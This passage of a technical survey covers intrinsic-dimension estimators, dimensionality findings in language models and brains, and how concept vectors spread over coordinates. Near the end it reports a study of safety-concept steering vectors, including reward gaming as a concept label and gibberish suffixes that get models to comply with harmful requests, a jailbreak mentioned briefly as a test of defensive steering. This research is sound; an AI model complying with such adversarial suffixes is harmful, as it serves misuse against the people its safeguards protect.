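Without the last point, the best-fitting line through the origin has a slope of 2.02, so the points appear to lie on a two-dimensional surface. Real applications use hundreds or thousands of points, and Facco and colleagues drop the 10% with the largest ratios. In their tests with 2,500 points, the trimmed estimates were 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a Swiss roll, a sheet rolled up in three dimensions. For a 20-dimensional cloud with extreme outliers, the estimate was 6.05 without trimming and 22.16 with it.

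Hadfield (2026) notes in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* that the formula becomes $\ln 2/\ln\mu$ for a single typical ratio $\mu$. A median ratio of 1.072 gives 10 dimensions, and a median of 1.035 gives 20. At 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is typically only 3.5% further away than the first, so small disturbances to the distances can noticeably change the estimate.

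The maximum-likelihood estimator, which Levina and Bickel introduced in 2004, uses $k$ neighbours. If $T_i$ is the distance from a point to its $i$-th neighbour, the estimate at that point is

$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k}{T_i}\right]^{-1}.$$

For neighbours at distances 1, 1.5 and 2, the two logarithms are 0.693 and 0.288. Their average is 0.490, and the inverse of that gives an estimate of 2.04. Researchers then combine the estimates from all points, often by averaging their inverses.

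Both estimators depend on scale. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a plane and added a tiny amount of noise in 20 other directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave the correct dimension, 2. In larger samples the neighbours were closer together, so the noise mattered more and the estimate rose. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a third estimator, Gride, which can change the scale without discarding points. It compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the fourth and the second or the 64th and the 32nd. This also makes the estimate less sensitive to noise.

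### What researchers have measured in language models

In language models, estimates of intrinsic dimension are far smaller than the layer width. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ran six models on Wikipedia passages and collected about 1,800 residual-stream vectors per layer, from every token position.

| Model | Width | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, maximum likelihood | Last layer, maximum likelihood |
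|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

In all six models, the estimate rises to a peak in the middle layers and then falls towards the output. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) found a similar hump in 28 open models that answered multiple-choice questions and simple reasoning problems. Its estimates, from the last token of each prompt, mostly lay between 5 and 37. The hump was clear in the outputs of the MLP layers but much smoother in the residual stream, and it appeared only where a model did much better than the baseline.

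Joshi and colleagues also decoded an answer from the residual stream at each layer. On some tasks, accuracy jumped just after the dimension peaked, which they read as a sign that a model compresses its representation as it converges on an answer. They describe this link as only a correlation. The dimension in the last layer was weakly related to accuracy, and the relationship disappeared among models that beat the baseline.

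The estimate is related more closely to how uncertain a model's next-word predictions are. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) measured the dimension of the cloud formed by a prompt's 1,024 tokens, for each of 2,244 prompts in four models. Prompts whose words were harder for the model to predict had higher dimensions, and the correlation was present from the early layers on. A toy calculation suggests a reason. If the possible next-word distributions fill a $D$-dimensional simplex evenly, their average entropy is close to $\ln D$. Real predictions need not be spread so evenly, and in Llama 3 8B the correlation between the log dimension of the final outputs and their entropy was 0.6.

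Shuffling the words of a prompt raises this estimate for the token vectors within one prompt, but lowers it for the last-token vectors of many prompts. Words within a text share a subject, which keeps their vectors on a lower-dimensional surface, and shuffling disrupts this structure. Across texts, each last-token vector summarizes everything before it, and a model can form fewer distinct summaries of shuffled text. The estimate is typically around 10 within a single prompt and 40 across prompts.

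In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) used the second set-up to separate meaning from surface form. They generated 17-word sentences from a template with 12 slots and 50 possible words per slot. In one version, every slot varied freely. In the others, they tied neighbouring slots together in groups of two, three or four, leaving six, four or three free choices respectively. They also made a shuffled copy of each version, and measured the TwoNN dimension and the number of principal components needed for 99% of the variance.

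Both measures were higher when the sentences had more free choices, but shuffling lowered the intrinsic dimension and raised the linear one. The linear dimension also closely followed the size of each dataset after compression with gzip, which compresses text without using its meaning. The rank correlation was at least 0.86 in all but two of the nine models, both small Pythia models. For intrinsic dimension, it was between −0.36 and 0.05. Lee and colleagues conclude that nonlinear dimension reflects meaning and linear dimension reflects form.

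That conclusion is based largely on shuffling text, which makes the text unfamiliar as well as meaningless. The estimate also does not equal the number of free choices, since going from three free choices to twelve raised it by about 25.

### Why the estimates are not true dimensions

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the common estimators do not track the true dimension of a network's representations, even in relative terms. Their proof uses Lipschitz functions, which never increase the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor. A Lipschitz function can bend, fold, stretch or flatten a line, but it can't turn the line into a filled square. Matrix multiplication, ReLU, softmax, normalization and residual addition are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. The true dimension therefore can't rise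 from one layer to the next.

Nearly every study finds that the estimated intrinsic dimension rises in the early layers. Researchers knew that TwoNN and maximum likelihood underestimate high intrinsic dimensions, and they usually treat the result as a lower bound. A consistent bias would still let them compare layers, and it could not turn a fall into a rise. The rise also remains when each kind of input is measured separately, as it did in the image model ResNet-34 for pictures from a single category.

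Schulte and Rügamer have a simpler argument for language models. A vocabulary is finite, so all possible finite texts produce at most a countable set of separate activation vectors. Such a set has dimension zero, so every layer of every language model has an intrinsic dimension of zero by the strict definition.

This second argument is correct, but it mostly shows that the strict definition is the wrong one to use. A printed photograph also consists of separate dots, but calling it two-dimensional at reading distance is still useful. Facco and colleagues did not want the strict value either. A molecule with $N$ atoms can in principle move in $3N$ directions, but they wanted to count only the "soft" ones, in which the molecule moves noticeably.

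An estimate of intrinsic dimension at a finite scale can rise from one layer to the next without breaking the theorem. For example, 100 points on a ribbon of length 1 and width 0.001 are about 0.01 apart, so the ribbon looks like a line and the estimate is about 1. If the next layer stretches the width a thousandfold, the ribbon becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2, even though the true dimension is 2 in both layers.

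The proof also applies less directly to last-token measurements than to image models, because it concerns a layer's whole state, which in a transformer includes the vectors of all tokens. If every prompt ends with a question mark, the last-token vectors may be identical before the first layer and differ after it, because attention has copied in information from earlier words. This change from a single point to many points doesn't contradict the proof.

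The estimates may measure something close to effective rank. Schulte and Rügamer ran Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratio towards one and raises the estimated dimension. For example, if typical distances of 10 and 12 grow to 20 and 22, the single-ratio formula gives a dimension of 7.3 instead of 3.8. Layer width is constant, so it can't explain the change, and the average angle between vectors hardly moved. But the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, from which effective rank is calculated, rose and fell across the layers in almost the same way as the estimated dimension.

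Hadfield's work points to a mathematical reason. In a Gaussian cloud, the squared distance between two random points is a sum with one term per principal axis, weighted by the variance along that axis. Patnaik's standard approximation replaces this sum with a simpler one that has equal weights, and the number of terms in the new sum is the participation ratio. In such a cloud, neighbour distances and the spectrum carry much of the same information.

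This does not necessarily contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that linear and nonlinear measures moved in opposite directions, because Schulte and Rügamer compared layers, while Lee and colleagues compared datasets. The number of components needed to explain 99% of the variance also depends heavily on tiny eigenvalues that barely affect the entropy. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) makes the general point that intrinsic dimension, covariance rank and effective rank measure different properties and need not agree.

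Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IDEST*, raise a separate objection about how the points are spaced. They placed up to 200 points at even intervals along a helix, a curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1. The TwoNN estimate went to infinity, because almost every point on such a curve has two equally distant neighbours, so the ratio of the two distances is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Maximum likelihood also gave the wrong answer. On an evenly spaced line with $k = 4$, the neighbours are at distances 1, 1, 2 and 2, and the formula gives about 2.2 instead of 1. Both methods fail because they assume that points fall at random, with some pairs close together by chance.

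Their alternative connects all the points with the shortest possible network of straight links, called a minimum spanning tree. Adding points barely changes the total length on a curve, but on a plane, four times as many points give about twice the length. In general, the length for $n$ points grows as $n^{(d-1)/d}$, so the growth rate gives $d$. On the helix, this method gives the correct value of 1. Activations from random texts are unlikely to be as regular as the helix, so the example matters less for them than for models whose training pushes representations apart, including many of the self-supervised image models that Mordacq and colleagues study.

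### What the numbers are good for as comparisons

Even comparisons of intrinsic dimension can mislead if the datasets differ in more than the property being studied. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared 10,000 text fragments ending in nouns with 10,000 ending in prepositions. In Qwen3-8B, the nouns had a clearly higher dimension in nearly every layer. With 25 different words from each class and 400 fragments per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

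The cause was word repetition, because vectors for the same word in different contexts form a cluster. The researchers used Gride with the 128th neighbour. The original sample had only about 43 different prepositions, so each appeared over 200 times. A point's 128 nearest neighbours could therefore all be the same word, and the estimate then measured how one word varies with context. With more than 2,600 nouns, each appeared about four times, so nearly all of a point's neighbours were other words and the estimate measured the variety of the vocabulary. For $N$ fragments and the $k$-th neighbour, the estimate switches from one to the other at $N/k$ different words, which is 78 here. Osman and colleagues confirmed this rule in eight models.

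The peak in the middle layers survived this test, appearing at several scales both within clusters of the same word and across the vocabulary. A second, sharper peak near the output appeared only at the switch between the two, and the researchers regard it as an artefact. The middle-layer peak is therefore probably a real feature of language models, whether or not "dimension" is the right name for it. The difference between coherent and shuffled text also seems fairly reliable, since shuffling keeps the words the same, although it can change which word comes last.

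Some comparisons of intrinsic dimension have predictive value. Across 33 self-supervised image models, Mordacq and colleagues found that models with a lower spanning-tree dimension tended to have more accurate linear probes (rank correlation about −0.8). Viswanathan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate malicious from harmless prompts using a prompt's dimension at each layer of Llama. On three datasets of prompts with 500 to 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 90–94%. In one dataset the harmless texts came from a different source, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognize the source. For prompts of 100 to 200 tokens, accuracy fell to 60–89%.

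These are predictions about accuracy and about kinds of text. Neither says whether a researcher could localize a behaviour.

### What a low intrinsic dimension means for straight directions

Probes, steering and SAEs all use straight directions, and the number of directions to find depends on the embedding dimension. An intrinsic dimension estimate of 20 in a layer with 2,048 dimensions therefore doesn't mean there are only 20 directions to find. For example, the ring with narrow bell curves has one variable but a participation ratio of 39.

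Language models seem to represent a few concepts, such as the days of the week, in roughly circular form, and even a flat circle causes problems for probing and steering. A probe along one direction can read only $\cos\theta$, which is the same for 60 degrees and −60 degrees, so it takes two directions to recover the angle. Steering is harder because no single vector turns every point by the same angle. Adding (−1, 1) to the point at 0 degrees, (1, 0), moves it to (0, 1), which is at 90 degrees. Adding the same vector to the point at 180 degrees, (−1, 0), gives (−2, 1), which is well off the circle, where the model may never have had to process anything.

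Bending the ring into more dimensions can make it easier to read, because each short arc then has its own direction, which a linear probe can pick out. Jazayeri and Ostojic point out that high-dimensional embeddings help downstream circuits read variables without interference, but generalize somewhat less well. An SAE, though, could split the ring into dozens of features, one per arc, with nothing in the feature list to show that they all belong to one variable.

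Activations can have a low intrinsic dimension without being curved. Suppose a layer has 1,000 concepts, each with its own straight direction, and any one text activates five of them at varying strengths. Near any point, the activations vary in only five ways, so the intrinsic dimension is 5, but the full set of activations can span as many as 1,000 dimensions. SAEs assume this sparse, linear arrangement, and it produces the same gap between the two counts as a tightly bent surface. Mabrok found that small neighbourhoods in GPT-2 and similar models are almost flat, but this fits both arrangements, because a smooth curved surface is also almost flat up close.

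## What dimensionality has and has not explained in the brain

Neuroscientists were measuring the dimensionality of neural activity well before interpretability researchers did. In the early 2000s they began to analyse dozens or hundreds of neurons together, and they repeatedly found that a handful of principal components accounted for most of the activity. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience’s red herring?*, recalls that this was surprising because it happened in circuits as different as the locust's olfactory system and the primate prefrontal cortex, which is involved in memory and planning. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, surveyed 20 such experiments, one of which had reduced 300 recorded units to 3 dimensions.

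Low counts like these could mean that the brain computes in a simple way. They could also mean that the experiments were simple.

### A simple task puts a ceiling on the count

Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, favoured the second explanation. When a monkey repeats the same few arm movements, its neural activity varies in only a few ways, so recording more neurons won't raise the number of dimensions.

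The 2017 paper turns this into a theorem. Suppose a monkey's reach for one target lasts a time $T$. The pattern of activity changes smoothly and takes about $\tau$ to become appreciably different, so its path can turn into a new dimension only about $T/\tau$ times. The exact limit is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times that ratio. For one monkey, with $T$ = 600 milliseconds and $\tau$ = 126 milliseconds, this allows at most 3.8 dimensions.

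If the monkey reaches in directions all around a circle, the same argument applies to the angle. In this monkey the pattern changed appreciably about every 1.82 radians (call this $\Delta$), which allows 2.75 dimensions. Multiplying the two limits gives what Gao and Ganguli call the neural task complexity:

$$\mathrm{NTC} = \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{T}{\tau}\cdot\frac{2\pi}{\Delta} = \frac{4T}{\tau\Delta} \approx 10.5.$$

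The participation ratio can't exceed this number or the number of recorded neurons, whichever is smaller.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons | 109 | 42 |
| Neural task complexity | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Participation ratio | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The dimension hardly changed when Gao and colleagues dropped two thirds of monkey H's neurons, or half of monkey G's, from the data for a single direction or a single moment. Their theorem implies that the dimension would stay below these ceilings even in a recording of all 500 million or so neurons in a macaque's motor cortex, provided the unrecorded neurons vary as smoothly as the recorded ones.

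Gao and colleagues conclude that activity in motor cortex is about as high-dimensional as it could be. This slightly overstates the result for one monkey, whose activity had 4.6 dimensions out of a possible 8.6. A random smooth surface with no other structure would also reach the maximum, so we can learn about the circuit from its dimensionality only when that number is far below both limits. Gao and colleagues construct an example, a fast network whose connections amplify a few patterns and damp all the others.

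Interpretability researchers can record every neuron, which removes one limit on the dimensionality they can measure, but the task still imposes another. For a finite set of stimuli with one activity pattern each, the task complexity is the number of stimuli. A prompt template with two subjects and two verbs produces four prompts, whose activity patterns can vary along at most three dimensions around their average, however large the model is. Low dimensionality for some behaviour may therefore reflect the prompts used to study it.

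The same theory implies that distributed activity is easier to study when an experimenter can record only a small part of a network. The number of neurons needed to recover the shape of the activity at a given precision grows only with the logarithm of the task complexity, as long as the activity is spread over many neurons in no special arrangement. If only a few neurons are active at a time, a random sample can miss them and give a distorted picture.

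### Mixed neurons are hard to read and easy to use

Other researchers asked how high dimensionality might be useful. A neuron has pure selectivity if it responds to one feature, such as colour, regardless of the others. It has nonlinear mixed selectivity if its response to a combination of features differs from the sum of its responses to each feature.

Miller and Fusi (2013) explain the benefit with the exclusive-or problem, using pairs of pictures. The same logic applies if blue squares and green diamonds earn a reward but blue diamonds and green squares do not.

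| Object | "Blue" neuron | "Square" neuron | Mixed neuron | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Blue diamond | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Green square | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Green diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

A linear readout multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. With only the two pure neurons, no weights can separate the rewarded objects from the unrewarded ones. The sums for the two rewarded objects add up to the same total as the sums for the two unrewarded ones, so the first pair can't both be above the threshold while the second pair are both below it. Adding the third neuron makes the separation possible, because "blue" plus "square" minus twice "mixed" gives 0 for the rewarded objects and 1 for the others.

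The mixed neuron is harder to interpret, though. Averaged over shapes, it responds at 0.5 to blue objects and 0 to green ones, so an experimenter who studied only colour would mistake it for a weak "blue" neuron. One who studied only shape would mistake it for a weak "square" neuron.

Adding this neuron also raises the dimension. The four objects were the corners of a flat square and are now the corners of a tetrahedron, so the rank rises from 2 to 3. But the participation ratio rises only from 2 to 2.12, so it barely reflects the change that makes the problem solvable.

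Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, generalize the example: high-dimensional activity lets a simple linear readout produce a huge number of different responses. They and their collaborators had tested this in 2013 in monkeys that had to remember two objects and their order. The task had 24 conditions, counting the possible objects and the two kinds of memory test. Using 237 prefrontal neurons, the researchers estimated how many ways a linear readout could divide the conditions into two groups, and defined the dimension as the base-2 logarithm of that number. The dimension reached its maximum of 24 after they added artificial neurons with the same statistics as the real ones. It stayed below 8 in a simulated population with pure selectivity.

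The dimension also tracked the monkeys' success. It was close to its maximum (12 for this one kind of test) on trials where they recalled the objects correctly, and it fell significantly on error trials. A readout could still identify both objects as accurately on error trials as on correct ones, but the nonlinear mixing was weaker. This is probably the best case in neuroscience of a dimension count predicting function, and it is impressive partly because decoding the objects one at a time would have missed the difference.

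High dimensionality can also come from readable neurons. For example, 24 neurons that each responded to only one condition, different for each neuron, would produce the same 24 dimensions. The researchers had to rule this out separately, by checking how many conditions each neuron responded to.

Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, treat a code with one neuron per combination of features as the extreme case of mixing, and it resists noise well. With two features, this code uses one active neuron per object, while a pure code, in which each neuron responds to a single feature, uses two. Two objects that differ in one feature are equally far apart in both codes, so the mixed code separates objects better at equal energy. Any rotation of the code preserves this separation, even one that makes nearly every neuron respond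 to every object, so the benefit doesn't depend on whether single neurons are readable.

### A spectrum with no natural cutoff

Larger recordings challenged the view that cortical activity is low-dimensional. Simons Foundation's *Power Law Discovery May Explain Why You Can See the Forest* (2019) describes how Stringer, Pachitariu and their colleagues recorded 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice viewing nearly 3,000 natural images. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), they reported that the variance of the $n$-th principal component was proportional to $1/n$. Natural images also have a power-law spectrum, but the neural pattern persisted when the researchers removed that structure from the images, so the images' spectrum does not fully explain it.

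With a $1/n$ spectrum, the participation ratio never settles. It would be about 58 for 10,000 components and 126 for a million.

The group also proved that the variances have to fall at least about this fast. If they fell more slowly, tiny changes in the image would dominate the activity. According to the abstract of a talk at ENS in Paris, the exponent must be at least $1 + 2/d$ for inputs that vary in $d$ ways. Natural images vary in many ways, so their limit is close to 1. For images that vary in only two ways, the limit is 2, so the variance is concentrated in far fewer dimensions. When the researchers showed the mice simpler sets of images, the spectra followed the limit. Much as in the reaching experiments, the dimension depended on what the experimenters chose to present.

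The exact form of the law is in dispute. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, by Pospisil and Pillow, uses estimators that are less affected by noise. It fits the mouse data with two exponents, one for the early components and a steeper one for the late components. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to one in macaques too, but from only 166 neurons.

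Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) provided the human counterpart in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*. They used brain scans of people who had each viewed about 10,000 natural scenes several times. They kept only variance that recurred when a person saw the same image again, and tested it on images left out of the fit. The spectrum of this variance was consistent with a power law over almost four orders of magnitude, and different people shared many of the dimensions.

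Gauthaman and colleagues conclude that the dimensionality of these representations is "ill-defined", because any estimate reflects the number of images or recording channels instead of the cortex. They call it unbounded. But their fitted exponent for one participant was 1.6, and the participation ratio of a spectrum with that exponent levels off at about 4.5, no matter how many components it has. The same cortex could go into one paper as unbounded and into another as having fewer than five dimensions. (They warn that the exponent itself depends on the estimator, so one can't compare it directly with the value for mice.)

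### Whether the count grows with the number of neurons

The participation ratio has an exact formula in terms of pairs of neurons, which Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, use to predict what happens in larger recordings:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{N}{1 + v^2 + (N-1)(m^2 + s^2)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of neurons, $v$ is how much their variances differ, $m$ is the average covariance between two neurons, and $s$ is how much the covariances differ. The last three are relative to the average variance. Suppose all neurons are equally variable, and their correlations average zero but have a typical size of 0.05, which most experimenters would call nearly independent. Because these weak correlations add up across many pairs, the participation ratio is only 163 for 275 neurons and 385 for 10,000, and it can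 never exceed $1/0.05^2 = 400$.

Dahmen and colleagues estimate that the ratio levels off by a few thousand neurons in mouse visual cortex. They recorded only 125 to 520 neurons at a time, so they checked the method on images of a different region, where predictions from 275 neurons agreed well with direct measurements of up to 10,000. Wang and colleagues found that the ratio also levels off in zebrafish when they sampled neurons at random from the whole brain.

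*Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, by Manley, Demas and colleagues, seems to contradict this. They imaged a million neurons across the mouse cortex and found that the dimension kept growing with the number of neurons, but also that sixteen dimensions held half of the variance. This keeps the participation ratio at 64 or below, even if the other half is spread over infinitely many dimensions. Both findings can be true, but the unbounded growth must be in a measure of dimension that gives weight to small components.

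The levelling-off does carry information about the overall strength and pattern of the circuit's wiring, but it doesn't identify the neurons that perform a particular function. In Dahmen and colleagues' models, strong recurrent connections (those that feed activity back into the same network) widen the spread of correlations and so lower the dimension.

### Learning can move the count either way

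Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, found that dimensionality fell as two macaques learned an exclusive-or rule from scratch. One might expect it to rise with learning if high dimension helps an animal solve problems. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape, and the combination predicted whether they would get a reward. As they learned, they looked away early more often on trials that would bring no reward.

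The researchers recorded 376 prefrontal neurons over the course of training, with a new sample in each session. Trials varied in colour, shape and the width of the shape, which made eight kinds of trial. Width did not affect the reward. The researchers measured dimension as the average accuracy of a linear readout over all 35 ways to divide the eight kinds into two groups of four. This average fell during learning. Readouts of colour, shape and width became less accurate, but readouts of the rule stayed about as accurate as before. The share of variance in the first principal component rose from 47% to 58%.

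Individual neurons also changed. Early on, they responded to random mixtures of colour, shape and their combination. Later, most of the structure in their responses reflected the rule. When the monkeys moved on to new stimuli with the same rule, the new responses aligned with the old ones.

*Dimensionality, information and learning in prefrontal cortex* (Bartolo, Saunders and colleagues, 2020) had reported that learning raises the dimension. In every block of 80 trials, monkeys saw two new pictures and had to learn either which picture or which direction of gaze brought more reward. Across all blocks, 25 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variance, and the dimension grew faster across the blocks in which the monkeys learned about pictures. This result probably differs from that of Wójcik and colleagues because it pools activity from blocks with different pictures. Activity within one block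 may have been low-dimensional, but each new pair of pictures moved it into a new region. In the study by Wójcik and colleagues, the rule stayed the same for weeks, so the monkeys could ignore everything else.

In these studies, the link between dimension and performance also varied from task to task. A fall in dimension accompanied errors in the memory task, where every combination of objects mattered, but success in the exclusive-or task.

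### When a low dimension implies a few types of neuron

None of the experiments so far explains why the dimensionality of a whole population's activity should constrain what single neurons do. Rotating that activity changes every neuron's responses but not the covariance spectrum. But a brain can't rotate its activity freely, because firing rates can't be negative.

*Embedding dimension of neural manifolds and the structure of mixed selectivity* (Langdon and Engel, 2025) proves a link between the dimension of population activity and the response patterns of single neurons. The theorem concerns recurrent networks in which each neuron turns its summed input into a firing rate through a nonlinear function. As the total variance beyond the $n$-th principal component goes to zero, the number of functional cell types (groups of neurons with similar responses) converges to $n$. Random mixed selectivity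 can arise only when the dimension is high. The result depends on the nonlinearity and does not hold for the synaptic activations. Langdon and Engel confirmed it in trained networks whose dimension they controlled and in recordings from across the mouse brain.

In a simple example, 101 neurons have preferred angles evenly spaced around a circle. Each neuron's input is the cosine of the difference between its preferred angle and the current one, so the inputs lie in two dimensions. Its firing rate equals its input, with negative values replaced by zero. Each neuron starts and stops firing at a different pair of angles, so no neuron's response is a weighted sum of the others', and the rates span all 101 dimensions. The rates could lie in a few dimensions only if the neurons shared a few preferred angles, which would make them a few types.

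The theorem would be easy to misuse here. It applies only when the leftover variance is zero, and a low participation ratio doesn't guarantee that. The participation ratio of those 101 rates is only 2.7, because most of the extra dimensions have very little variance. Anyone who rounded it to three and looked for three cell types would instead find a continuous ring.

The theorem probably has limited reach in real cortex. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Fusi and Paninski compared single-neuron responses with population geometry in more than 40 cortical regions of mice making decisions. They found that the responses were rarely categorical and the geometry was always high-dimensional. The theorem is at most suggestive for transformers, because their neurons have a nonlinearity but don't form a recurrent firing-rate network, and the residual stream lacks the nonlinearity the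 proof depends on.

### The red-herring charge

By 2026, researchers had confidently reported both low and high dimensionality, sometimes for the same kind of cortex. In an essay, Perich asks whether the concept of dimensionality has become a distraction. He fears that arguments about whether neural activity is high- or low-dimensional may never explain the computations that people want to understand.

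Perich argues that the reports mostly don't conflict, because some concern intrinsic dimension and others embedding dimension. He gives the example of grid cells in rats, which fire at regularly spaced places as the animal moves. Across more than a hundred neurons, their activity occupies about six linear dimensions. Within those six, it lies on the surface of a doughnut, a two-dimensional surface with a three-dimensional shape. Perich counts at least three valid answers for the activity's dimension, and which is most useful depends on the experimenter's goal.

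Humphries (2020) draws a related distinction between a weak principle, that reducing dimensions is a convenient way to make sense of data, and a strong one, that the circuit computes using the reduced dimensions. Perich's reply fully defends the weak principle but supports the strong one less, because a choice that depends on the experimenter's goal can't by itself establish how the circuit works.

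### What this means for forecasting

Evidence from the brain counts against the forecasting claim's first premise, that distributedness is one well-defined quantity. Two laboratories can measure the same animals and get dimensionalities that differ by any factor, depending on how much weight their formulas give to small components. The evidence does support a weaker version of the premise. When the formula and the set of conditions were fixed, changes in dimensionality between correct and error trials, and between early and late training, have been informative. Anyone who measures a language model's dimensionality this way would do well to also report the maximum that the prompts allow.

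The fourth premise, that concepts get harder to localize as they become more distributed, holds for some methods and reverses for others. It fits the reading of single neurons fairly well. In the exclusive-or experiment, the neurons were randomly mixed while the dimension was high and became selective for the rule as the dimension fell. But high dimension helps linear readouts, such as probes, because it makes more distinctions available. A forecast of what interpretability can find would therefore have to specify at least the method.

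These neuroscience experiments also can't provide the direct test, because they recorded activity without switching off the neurons in question. They therefore can't show whether a small group of neurons was sufficient, necessary or specific. The error trials come closest to a prediction, but there dimensionality predicted the monkey's performance, not a researcher's chance of finding the cells behind it.

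## How many neurons carry a concept

Rotating a layer's activations leaves every dimension count unchanged, so researchers can't use those counts to find out how many neurons or coordinates a concept involves. That takes a formula that depends on the axes. A common choice starts from a single vector, such as a direction that researchers have found for "deception", and applies the participation ratio to its squared entries:

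$$\mathrm{PR}(v) = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^4}.$$

The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) has a participation ratio of 1, and (1, 1, 1, 1) has a ratio of 16/4 = 4. In the tilted cat-and-dog code, the "cat" direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has a ratio of 1.85. Its ratio was 1 before the tilt, even though "cat" takes up one dimension in both codes.

### A random direction already looks distributed

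Even a direction chosen at random involves a large share of the units, so a high ratio means little without a baseline. Suppose each of the vector's $d$ entries is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared entry is then 1 and the average fourth power is 3, so for large $d$

$$\mathrm{PR}(v) \approx \frac{d^2}{3d} = \frac{d}{3}.$$

The ratio is a third of the width because normal draws vary in magnitude. The largest tenth of the entries account for about 44% of the squared length.

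In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, the baseline for a random direction is about 1,365. A concept vector with a ratio of 400 is more than three times as concentrated as that, even though 400 may sound high. A low ratio can also be misleading, because outlier coordinates limit this ratio just as they limit the covariance version. A single coordinate with 10% of the vector's squared length keeps the ratio at or below 100.

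### A thousand concepts, one direction each

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety. Each concept was paired with an opposite, such as pursuing a goal honestly versus gaming the reward. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories per side, and matching stories shared a setup. The researchers ran the stories through six models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and averaged the residual-stream activations for each side. The difference between the two averages gave one vector per pair in each layer.

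These vectors worked well as detectors, but they were far from precise. The researchers ranked 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages by how closely their activations aligned with each vector, and a separate language model checked the top candidates. In all three model families, the check confirmed at least one clear example for every vector and at least 16 for about 99% of them. Roughly half of the candidates failed the check.

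The vectors also steered the models' answers. Scherbakov and colleagues added them to the residual stream while the models answered neutral prompts, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 2 on expression of the concept, relevance and fluency. The combined score averaged about 1.2 at each model's best setting, and they report an effect for almost every pair. But steering Qwen3-8B towards the opposite of the named concept at the highest strength made 47% of its answers badly repetitive.

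This is a hard case for the forecasting claim. The coordinates of the residual stream have no special role, so there is little reason for a concept vector to line up with a few of them, and a typical vector probably involves hundreds. If that kind of spread made concepts hard to find, subtracting two averages should not have found a thousand of them. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that only spread over neurons or components matters. But then forecasts would have to leave out spread over coordinates, which is the easiest measure to compute.

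Reading and steering also establish less than localizing does, because neither shows that the model needs the direction, and the evidence on specificity is mixed. In one test, the researchers used gibberish suffixes that get models to comply with harmful requests. Steering Qwen3-8B along five safety directions cut its average harmfulness score from 0.53 to 0.08, but random directions of the same length cut it to 0.38, about a third of the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the random directions did almost nothing. The suffixes also moved Llama's activations from "inclusive design" towards "exclusive design" almost as far as they moved them along any safety concept, probably because many of the vectors overlap. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high reading can come from a correlated direction.

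Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when he adds it at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steer well for one task, but their sum steers for a third, unrelated task. So steering a model towards a concept with a vector doesn't establish that the model has reserved that direction for the concept.

The concepts did differ in how much data they needed. With only eight stories per side, a vector could already separate new stories fairly well, but two vectors built from different sets of eight had a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) of only 0.39 to 0.47. More than half of such a vector's squared length is therefore sampling noise, which inflates the participation ratio. If the noise were spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, a concept that really involved 100 of them equally would have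 a measured ratio of about 400. A researcher who measures spread early and from few stories, as a forecast requires, would partly be measuring sample size.

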